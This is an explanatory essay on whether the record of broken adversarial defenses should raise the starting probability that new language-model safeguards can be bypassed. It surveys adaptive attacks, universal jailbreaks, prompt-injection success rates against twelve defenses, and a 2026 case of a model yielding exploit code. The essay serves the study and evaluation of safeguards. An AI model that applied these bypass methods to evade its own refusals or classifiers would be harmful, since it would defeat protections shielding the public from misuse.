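# Should the record of broken AI defenses set expectations for new safeguards?

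## Why the starting probability matters when testers find no bypass

A safeguard is any measure a company takes to keep a large language model it offers to the public from helping with weapons, hacking and similar harms. One safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Others work outside the model. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, scan requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Monitoring detects patterns of misuse afterwards, and companies can ban the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines refusal training, classifiers and bans with identity checks and cash rewards for people who report weaknesses.

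A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior and little else, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs a red-team campaign, in which people look for jailbreaks. Sometimes they find one, which proves that the version they tested can be bypassed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. When testers find no jailbreak, someone has to estimate how likely it is that one exists anyway.

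In June 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, a model developed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming the model before its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, still reported no universal jailbreak. Yet the company also wrote that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. That expectation can hardly have come from the tests, so it must have come mostly from what Anthropic already believed about safeguards in general.

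### What a clean result leaves open

The value of a clean result depends first on how the testers attacked. In a static evaluation, they try a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, they study the particular defense and design or optimize an attack against it. A defense is a method, usually published by researchers, that is supposed to resist a stated kind of attack. The two kinds of testing can produce very different results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested a defense called Spotlighting, which marks off the text a model should trust. It is supposed to stop prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads in order to turn it against its user. On a benchmark's static attacks, as few as 1% of injections worked. An adaptive search raised this attack success rate above 95%.

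If testers find no bypass using a fixed set of attacks, that is weak evidence that a defense works. Finding none with attacks adapted to the defense is much stronger evidence, but still not proof. Nasr and colleagues concede that even their own methods can at most fail to show that a defense is broken.

Testers have limited time and money. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, uses statistics from survival analysis, which can account for patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends. The study counts how many attack strategies testers try before one works, up to a fixed budget. If none works, the result shows only that testers did not succeed within that budget.

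Testers are also only some of the people who might attack a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports a large red-teaming campaign against classifier safeguards, lists this among its limitations. Another limitation it lists is that red-teamers were paid as soon as they had extracted half the detail an unsafeguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

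When testers report no bypass, it always means they found none that met the test's threshold. The follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), defined a universal jailbreak as one strategy that got detailed answers to all eight target queries, and it counted an answer if it earned at least 50% of an unsafeguarded model's score. A strategy that worked on seven of the eight would not have qualified, though a developer would surely want to know about it.

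### The same test, two readers

Suppose a testing campaign has a 60% chance of finding a bypass if one is within reach of the attackers the developer worries about. This chance is the campaign's detection power. If the campaign finds no bypass, how likely is it that those attackers can bypass the safeguard?

The answer depends on the prior, which is the probability a person gave to the safeguard being bypassable before testing began. This number cannot be obtained from the campaign. The posterior is the probability they give once they know the result.

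A reader whose prior is 95% expects that, of 1,000 safeguards that look to her like the new one, 950 can be bypassed and 50 are sound. Testers with 60% detection power would find a bypass in 570 of the 950 and miss it in the other 380. They would also find none in the 50 sound safeguards. Of the 430 safeguards with clean results, 380 can be bypassed, so her posterior is 380 out of 430, or about 88%.

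A second reader starts with a 50% probability that a safeguard can be bypassed. Out of 1,000 safeguards, he expects 500 to be bypassable and 500 to be sound. Testers would miss the bypass in 200 of the first group, so they would report no bypass for 700 safeguards, including those 200. When testers find no bypass, he therefore puts the probability that one exists at about 29%.

Neither reader has made a mistake, although the shared evidence widened their disagreement from 45 percentage points to about 60. In terms of odds, the first reader started at 19 to 1 in favor of "bypassable" and the second at even odds. A clean result from this campaign multiplies anyone's odds by 0.4, the chance of missing a bypass that exists, so the first reader's odds are still 19 times the second's. The campaign would have needed a detection power of about 95% to bring the first reader down to even odds. Running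 it again would help only to the extent that the new testers looked where the old ones had not.

The 60% figure is invented but not absurd. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a competition of more than 500 human participants on a selected subset of scenarios and defenses. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A developer relying on the search alone would have missed close to a third of the bypasses that people found. In all of these cases, a bypass existed and humans could find it, so the success rate could easily be lower against a harder target.

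If the test leaves the two readers this far apart, each should explain to the other where their starting number came from. It usually comes from a base rate, which is the share of some set of past cases (the reference class) that had the outcome in question. If nine of every ten comparable defenses were broken, 90% is a natural place to start, although people dispute which cases are comparable.

People easily neglect base rates, including when a test result is bad news. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a red-team tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that such pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless replies. If one attempt in twenty works, then 1,000 attempts contain 50 successes, of which the scorer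 flags 45, and 950 failures, of which it flags 285. Only about 14% of the flags are real, because failures far outnumber successes.

A developer's confidence in its own work cannot substitute for a base rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards for that model family the company's most robust yet. That may well be true, but safeguards can be better than earlier ones and still be bypassable. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarized the same document, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, though its testers had far more access than an ordinary user has.

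General pessimism from experts is more useful but hard to turn into a figure. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* quotes Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, as saying that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort." That sounds like a prior well above 50%, but we can't tell from the remark whether it is 70% or 99%, and the difference matters a lot after a clean test.

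### Existence, discovery and harm

The claim that a safeguard "can be broken" may mean that some bypass exists, that the attackers worth worrying about will find one, or that serious harm will follow. People often switch between these meanings, but each requires different evidence.

The claim that some bypass exists is the least demanding one. Hardly anyone disputes it for narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic wrote in its June statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. The 95% and the 50% in the example make sense only for a more demanding claim, such as that a universal jailbreak exists.

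Whether the attackers of concern will find a bypass depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguard. Clymer and colleagues assess the two separately. In their scenario, a developer has red-teamers record how long they spend evading safeguards and how many harmful requests they get answered, then plots effort against success. The developer compares this curve with an estimate of how long a would-be attacker would keep trying. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a universal jailbreak takes more effort than such a person would put in, he will not discover it, even though it exists. He might still buy it or read about it, so the developer keeps monitoring social media and black markets after release.

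To cause harm, a bypass must also give an attacker help that he could not easily have had elsewhere. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to produce code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut off access for everyone and restored it about two weeks later. The researchers had found a bypass, but when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and independent confirmation would be better, but the reasoning is sound regardless. Anthropic has since built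 it into a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which gives the lowest rating to a technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, however reliably it works.

The history of broken defenses bears mainly on the first of these claims, existence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defense would fail, not how hard it was to break. The record sometimes bears on discovery too, since a defense that a rented cluster can defeat in a day will not hold off anyone with a similar budget and similar access. It offers very little evidence about harm. For one of the 12 defenses in their study, for example, an attack succeeded if it made a model print a fixed phrase.

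A prior drawn from that history is therefore about whether a bypass exists. The reader who ends at 88% thinks there is probably a bypass, but she can give a lower probability to a criminal finding it, and a lower one still to catastrophe.

### Three views of the record

One view is that the record of broken defenses justifies a high starting probability that a new safeguard can be bypassed, even before considering its own test results. Nasr and colleagues are typical of this view. They bypassed 12 recent defenses, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and they present this as the continuation of a decade of similar failures.

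Others think a deployed product's safeguards differ in kind from a defense in a research paper, because several layers work together and the developer can watch for attacks and repair what fails. Anthropic's approach to Fable 5 fits this view. It expects people to find some jailbreaks, but relies on its classifiers to make successful ones take a lot of effort and on further layers to limit the damage.

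Another view is that testers should estimate the skill and time an attacker needs to find a bypass, rather than whether one exists, because one nearly always does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its results this way. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the expert time required rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

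## How defenses for image classifiers were published and then broken

The oldest evidence for the pessimistic view comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories such as trucks or horses. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it. In pictures, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, as researchers had demonstrated on neural networks by 2013. Over the following years, many papers proposed defenses, and other papers broke most of them.

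Failures of image-classifier defenses are easier to count than failures of a chatbot's safeguards because the field works with precise rules. A defense paper specifies the largest change an attacker may make, usually written ε. The most common limit, ℓ∞, caps how far any single pixel value may move, often at 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Another, ℓ2, caps the overall distance between the old picture and the new one. In most papers, the attacker also has white-box access, meaning he knows the system's design and parameters and can compute with them. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures the model still classifies correctly after the attacker alters them within the limit.

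Nobody can try every possible change to an image, so attacking a model gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A stronger attack may lower that bound.

### Four rounds of re-testing

Early attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly went badly, so researchers turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. The attacker either didn't know about the detector, knew its type but not its parameters, or knew everything about it. With full knowledge, they evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

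Six of the ten did much worse than their authors believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector had caught 99% of the examples that simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, since Carlini and Wagner trained this detector themselves and found that very difficult. Another scheme worked only because the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have blank borders, which the attacks happened to disturb. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures of ten kinds of object, the difference between attacked and ordinary pictures disappeared.

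Carlini and Wagner described one of the ten detectors they attacked as not completely broken, although their work is usually summarized as breaking all ten. This detector switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answers stayed the same. To evade it on CIFAR-10, they had to make changes about five times larger than without it, but people still could not see them.

Carlini and Wagner chose the three levels of attacker knowledge themselves, and two of the detectors had never been claimed to work on CIFAR-10, so the tests partly went beyond what the original papers had claimed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) avoided this problem by testing each defense under the conditions set in its own paper. It covered the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness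 without a mathematical proof. It left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed security only against black-box access, where the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses they studied relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The six had final accuracies from 0% to 9%, and one was a detection method whose authors said they had not intended it as a defense. The partial break succeeded 45% of the time. The two defenses that held both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples. The study's count of broken defenses is therefore six or seven of nine, depending on whether the partial break is included.

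A gradient tells an attacker, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the model's error fastest. The standard test attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Some defenses leave this attack without a usable gradient. They may include a step like rounding, which no gradient passes through, add randomness so that the gradient differs each time, or chain together so many computations that it shrinks to nothing or explodes. The test attack then makes no progress, and the reported accuracy is high. But images that fool the model still exist, just as close to the originals, and an attacker who works out the directions another way will find them. The paper introducing one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible." Athalye and colleagues used an attack that accounted for all the randomness and cut accuracy from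 32.8% to zero.

Researchers learned from this to some extent. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defense papers that tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defenses that had been presented at three leading conferences as robust to white-box attacks, choosing one per idea, and reported results for all of them. All thirteen were weaker than claimed, even though most had already been tested with adaptive attacks by the people who proposed them, and the new attacks needed only well-known tools. The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10. The permitted change to the image differs between defenses, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

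| Defense | Robust accuracy in the earlier evaluation | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, one of two versions | 55% | 37% |

The last three defenses kept much of their accuracy, but little of it came from the new ideas. The model underneath Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without the defense, and the other two ended up less accurate than ordinary adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues had expected Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to resist their attacks, because the original researchers seemed to have done everything right. They conclude that the original tests were too weak to support the claims, not that any of these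 ideas is worthless.

Some of the warning signs were visible in the papers. A graph in the paper on the error-correcting defense showed nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same gray square, so the test attack must have been failing. The paper presented the graph as evidence that the defense was sound.

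Combining defenses did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked combinations of weak defenses and found them hardly more resilient than their parts. Three of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study also combined several models, and the new attacks reduced all three to less than 5% accuracy. In each case the attacker had white-box access to the whole combination, which matters when comparing these results with a company's layered safeguards.

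Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defenses. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked. A skeptic could still object that experts who build a special attack for each target will make any defense look bad, and that the same experts keep doing it. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all the studies described so far in this history.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a fixed package called AutoAttack. Three are white-box attacks, and the fourth needs only the model's output scores. They ran the package with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers at recent conferences. They used models that the original researchers had released or supplied, and retrained others from published code.

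AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 models that involved no randomness. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for only 13 of them, and more than 30 for 8 of those 13. Randomized defenses did worse, losing more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

Counting any overstatement as a break gives 48 failures out of 49, or 98%, while counting only losses of more than 10 points gives 13, or 27%. The second figure probably underestimates how many defenses had serious flaws, because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defense it is attacking. It left one version of k-Winners-Take-All at 18.5% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for that defense and brought the version they tested to almost zero. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. The totals from the four studies shouldn't be added together, because some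 defenses appear in more than one.

### What survived

Adversarial training is the main success in this history. In the form that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues developed, it treats robustness as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and θ the model's parameters. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep that worst-case loss low on average. In practice, developers cannot solve the inner maximization exactly, so they run a gradient attack on each training picture and train the model on the result.

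The quality of that attack matters a great deal. One ICLR 2018 defense, thermometer encoding, changed how the model received pixel values. The model was trained against an attack developed for the same paper, and its reported robust accuracy was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what Mądry's method reaches without the encoding.

Mądry's own results have held up much better. His group's CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.0% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and AutoAttack lowered it only to 44.0%. The best model in the same comparison, which used extra training data, scored 59.5%. These models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Mądry's classifies 87% of them correctly, compared with about 95% for a standard network.

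Adversarial training survived in the sense that its authors had measured it honestly. An attacker can still fool that model on more than half of the pictures. The other defense from 2018 that survived had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack, for changes half as large, and Athalye and colleagues credit its authors with testing it against a strong attack. Both defenses can be bypassed on most pictures, as the results in their own papers showed.

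Training against ℓ∞ changes also gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, and larger pictures are harder to defend. On ImageNet, a dataset of detailed photographs, an adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's comparison classified 63% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 28% under attack, even though the attack's changes were limited to half the size usually allowed for CIFAR-10.

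Unlike adversarial training, certified defenses come with a proof that, for a given picture, no change within the limit can alter the model's answer, whatever attack anyone invents later. Some methods compute bounds on the network's output directly. Another, randomized smoothing, has the model classify many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives a distance, usually in ℓ2, within which no change to the picture could change the answer. Because the method uses a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Adding more noise can extend the distance, but it also makes the picture harder to classify.

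The robust accuracy that can be proven for a classifier can be far lower than the accuracy measured under attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) lists a certified classifier that guarantees 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 steps. The best adversarially trained model of the time, without extra data, kept about 79% under attack at that limit, though nobody could prove it. On MNIST the gap can be tiny. One certified model had a reported accuracy of 96.4% under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 94.0%, showing that the reported figure was too high, but it could not go below the 93.3% that the proof guaranteed.

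A certificate still covers only small changes of the stated kind, and an attacker can make other changes, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Athalye and colleagues excluded certified defenses from their case study, so a failure rate drawn from the nine papers they examined does not apply to those defenses.

Croce, Hein and others also set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses by a common standard. By late 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. It includes the second figure because other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack, so even the field's standard test can overestimate robustness.

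### Why detection was no shortcut

Tramèr proved that any detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 at least as well. Detection is therefore less of a shortcut than it seems, even though a model that can reject a suspicious picture does not have to work out what it shows.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture by at most ε/2. The new classifier runs the detector on the altered picture and, if the detector accepts it, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that picture. The search always succeeds, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance, a robust detector either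 rejects a picture or labels it correctly, so the returned label must be right.

The argument closely resembles one from the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The reverse also holds, so a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. Where robustness has been proven, the results for detectors and classifiers match closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector Tramèr found guaranteed 37% accuracy for changes of up to 8 steps, and the certified classifier guaranteed 39% for changes of up to 4 steps.

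The constructed classifier is too slow to use because its search would take far too long, but it provides a way to check other people's claims. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for ℓ2 changes of size 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either the result amounted to a huge, unreported breakthrough in classification, or the number was wrong. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a breakthrough of this sort. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later studies broke many of them outright.

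The weak point in the inference is its reliance on a slow search. Unlimited computing power may make a much better classifier possible, and a detector's claim could then be true without being remarkable. Tramèr concedes that this is unsettled, but he thinks the evidence points the other way. An adversarially trained model can reach 100% robust accuracy on its training images and still do far worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computing power.

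Passing the check is little evidence that a detector works. The Odds Are Odd was one of the two detectors that did not imply a breakthrough, and Tramèr and colleagues had already driven its detection rate from a claimed 71% to zero. The result is therefore a reason to doubt detectors with ambitious claims before anyone attacks them, but not a reason to trust those with modest claims. It also doesn't show that robustness is impossible. Tramèr points out that human vision is generally taken as proof that robust classifiers can exist.

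The theorem does not apply directly to the classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot. It assumes that the altered input is close to a harmless original, under a measure of distance that obeys ordinary geometry. Tramèr could not extend it even to images altered with stickers. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards can rewrite the entire message, so there may be no original to recover.

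## The broken language-model defenses and the case for a pessimistic prior

By 2020, nearly every paper proposing an image defense tried adaptive attacks on it. Researchers working on language models mostly abandoned this practice. According to Nasr and colleagues, papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection usually tested a defense on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack program on a small budget without adjusting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to the designs of twelve of these defenses. Their paper came out in October 2025 and went on to USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference. They work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and one of the twelve defenses, Model Armor, is a Google product.

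### Twelve defenses in four families

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage optimized to make the model refuse harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are filters that scan text for signs of an attack. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and looks for actions that occur in both runs, since those probably come from injected instructions.

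Nasr and colleagues attacked most of these with a search program that proposes attack texts, scores the model's responses and improves the most promising attempts. Against others they used reinforcement learning, training an attacking model by rewarding it for success. This succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, in every case tested against StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. The Data Sentinel paper had reported almost no missed attacks, but the attacker could redirect the protected model to a different task about as well as if there were no defense. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%.

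The other seven defenses can be added to any model. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) does simulated office and travel tasks while reading material that contains injected instructions. The table shows how often the injections worked. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per task.

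| Defense added | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

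The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from 1% to above 95%, but the 1% makes the defense look stronger than it was. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% came from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, where the attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defense. A low success rate on a static test may therefore reflect the underlying model more than the defense.

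The last column is less bleak. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a real reduction, though not enough to make the model secure. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they give no results for this. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. MELON did worse on another model, where an attacker who knew its design succeeded 95% of the time.

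Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by these figures. They tested each defense as its original paper did, so success against StruQ doesn't mean the same thing as success against Circuit Breakers. They also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because injections would necessarily fail against them in most of the chosen tasks.

In the human contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, participants beat every challenge without being told which defenses were in place. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% with a single run at each, whereas up to several hundred people tried. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% worked, depending on the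 model. The contest is therefore strong evidence that bypasses existed, but much weaker evidence that any particular attacker would have found one.

### Re-tests by other teams

Half a year before that study, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for eight defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases and two agents built on small open models, with white-box access to both the agent and the defense. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. With no defense, the agent built on Llama3-8B had followed only 9% of plain injections. Adaptive attacks on that agent with a defense therefore succeeded far more often than plain injections did without one.

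Much of this came from tailoring the attack to the defense. One defense flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, since automatically generated attack strings often look like gibberish. Against the other agent, these strings succeeded 24% of the time when generated without regard to the filter and 76% when generated to get past it. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense by itself and acknowledge that a combination might be stronger. Their eight defenses can't simply be added to the twelve in the later study, because both studies include a Protect AI detector and the sandwich technique.

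JBShield, a jailbreak defense, shows that even an adaptive test by a defense's designers can overstate its robustness. It flags a prompt when the model's internal activity shows both a pattern associated with harmful content and one associated with jailbreaks. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found no public code for that test and no detailed description of the attack, so they designed their own, again with white-box access. Attacks that targeted only the model's tendency to refuse succeeded 1% to 6% of the time. Attacks that also took the detector into account succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one.

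That best figure covers only the 88 of 100 prompts for which the attack produced a candidate. Counting all 100, the attack worked on 47. JBShield also has a part that corrects the model's internal activity when it detects a problem, and with this included the attack succeeded at most 30.7% of the time. So the claim of 0% was badly wrong, but the full system still stopped more than two thirds of attempts by an attacker who knew everything about it.

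How badly a defense breaks depends a lot on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all looked strong against fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones in up to 50% of cases. This confirms that adaptive attacks do better, but the rates are well below those that Nasr and colleagues report for the same three defenses. The two studies used different models and attack programs, so an adaptive attack success rate partly measures the strength of the attacker.

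More capable models show the same gap, with lower success rates. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, with each attacker adjusting to the previous responses. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time after 15 rounds, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the low end and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 11.1%. These averages hid large weaknesses in particular scenarios, including one where attacks on Opus succeeded 60% of the time. They also found that pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with a single attacker probably misses many successful attacks.

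### Defenses that held

Some defenses did survive adaptive testing in 2026, and most of them worked outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, learning from its failures. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

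*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a defense whose effectiveness is measured in tests with a mathematically proven boundary that prevents text the model reads from giving it authority to take an action. In the paper's own adaptive tests across 30 scenarios, no attacker got past this boundary, even with inside knowledge. The measured defense, which had stopped 94% of fixed attacks, did modestly worse against the adaptive ones.

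*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides thinner evidence. It tested a defense that enforces rules on an agent's actions from outside the model, and the attack success rate fell from 4.2% under fixed attacks to 2.6% under adaptive ones. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and they come from only three runs. The adaptive attacks were also probably not well adapted, since an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the fixed attacks and should do at least as well.

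One unbroken defense still depends on reading a model's internal activity. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement that checks for consistency across several layers of the network, then attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The result is promising, but nobody else has tried to break the replacement. The same was true of JBShield when its designers reported a 0% success rate from their own adaptive test.

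### The case for starting high

The first argument for assigning a high probability to a new safeguard being bypassed is how often this has happened. Researchers broke detectors for handwritten digits in 2017, defenses for color photographs in 2018 and 2020, and defenses for chatbots and email agents in 2025 and 2026. The data, the models and the kinds of attack all changed over that time. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote many of these studies, but Zhan and colleagues and Derya and Sunar reached similar results without him, so one group of unusually talented attackers can't fully explain the record.

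The attacker also benefits from going second, because a designer has to settle on a defense before knowing what attacks it will face, and the attacker can then study the finished product. Breaking a defense this way sometimes takes hardly any skill. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defense for systems that look up documents before answering, and reports that an attacker could defeat it after just reading its specification.

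The designers' own tests have also been little help in telling which defenses would last. Most of the twelve passed them. If nearly every breakable defense does, passing is weak evidence that a defense will hold. For example, if a static test revealed a bypass in only one of every ten breakable defenses, passing it would lower the odds of a bypass by only a tenth. A reader who started out 95% sure that a defense could be bypassed would still be just over 94% sure, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior.

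Some researchers now acknowledge this. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, claims robustness only to fixed attacks. An adaptive attack program made no progress against the defense because it never received a signal it could use to improve. *RAISED* does not count this result in the defense's favor, arguing that a failed optimization run is not evidence of robustness. A few years earlier, a paper would probably have presented such a result as its main finding.

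The attackers didn't need new ideas, either. Nasr and colleagues say that existing ones were enough once they applied them carefully, and that they noticed no completely new strategy among those their search found. The methods that broke these defenses were already public when the designers declared them robust. This makes the record more worrying for a new defense, because its designer has less reason to hope that breaking it would take a rare insight.

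Anthropic was also pessimistic about its own safeguards, despite favorable test results and an interest in seeming secure. In its June 2026 statement, it called Claude Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before, but still expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

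The statement is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic was arguing against a government order prompted by a narrow jailbreak, and the claim that every safeguard has weaknesses supported its case. The company says it had already told the public the same thing at launch, which makes the claim more credible. But the statement gives no figure or date, so it only supports a prior above one half that a universal jailbreak exists, not a more exact estimate.

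### Induction and explanation

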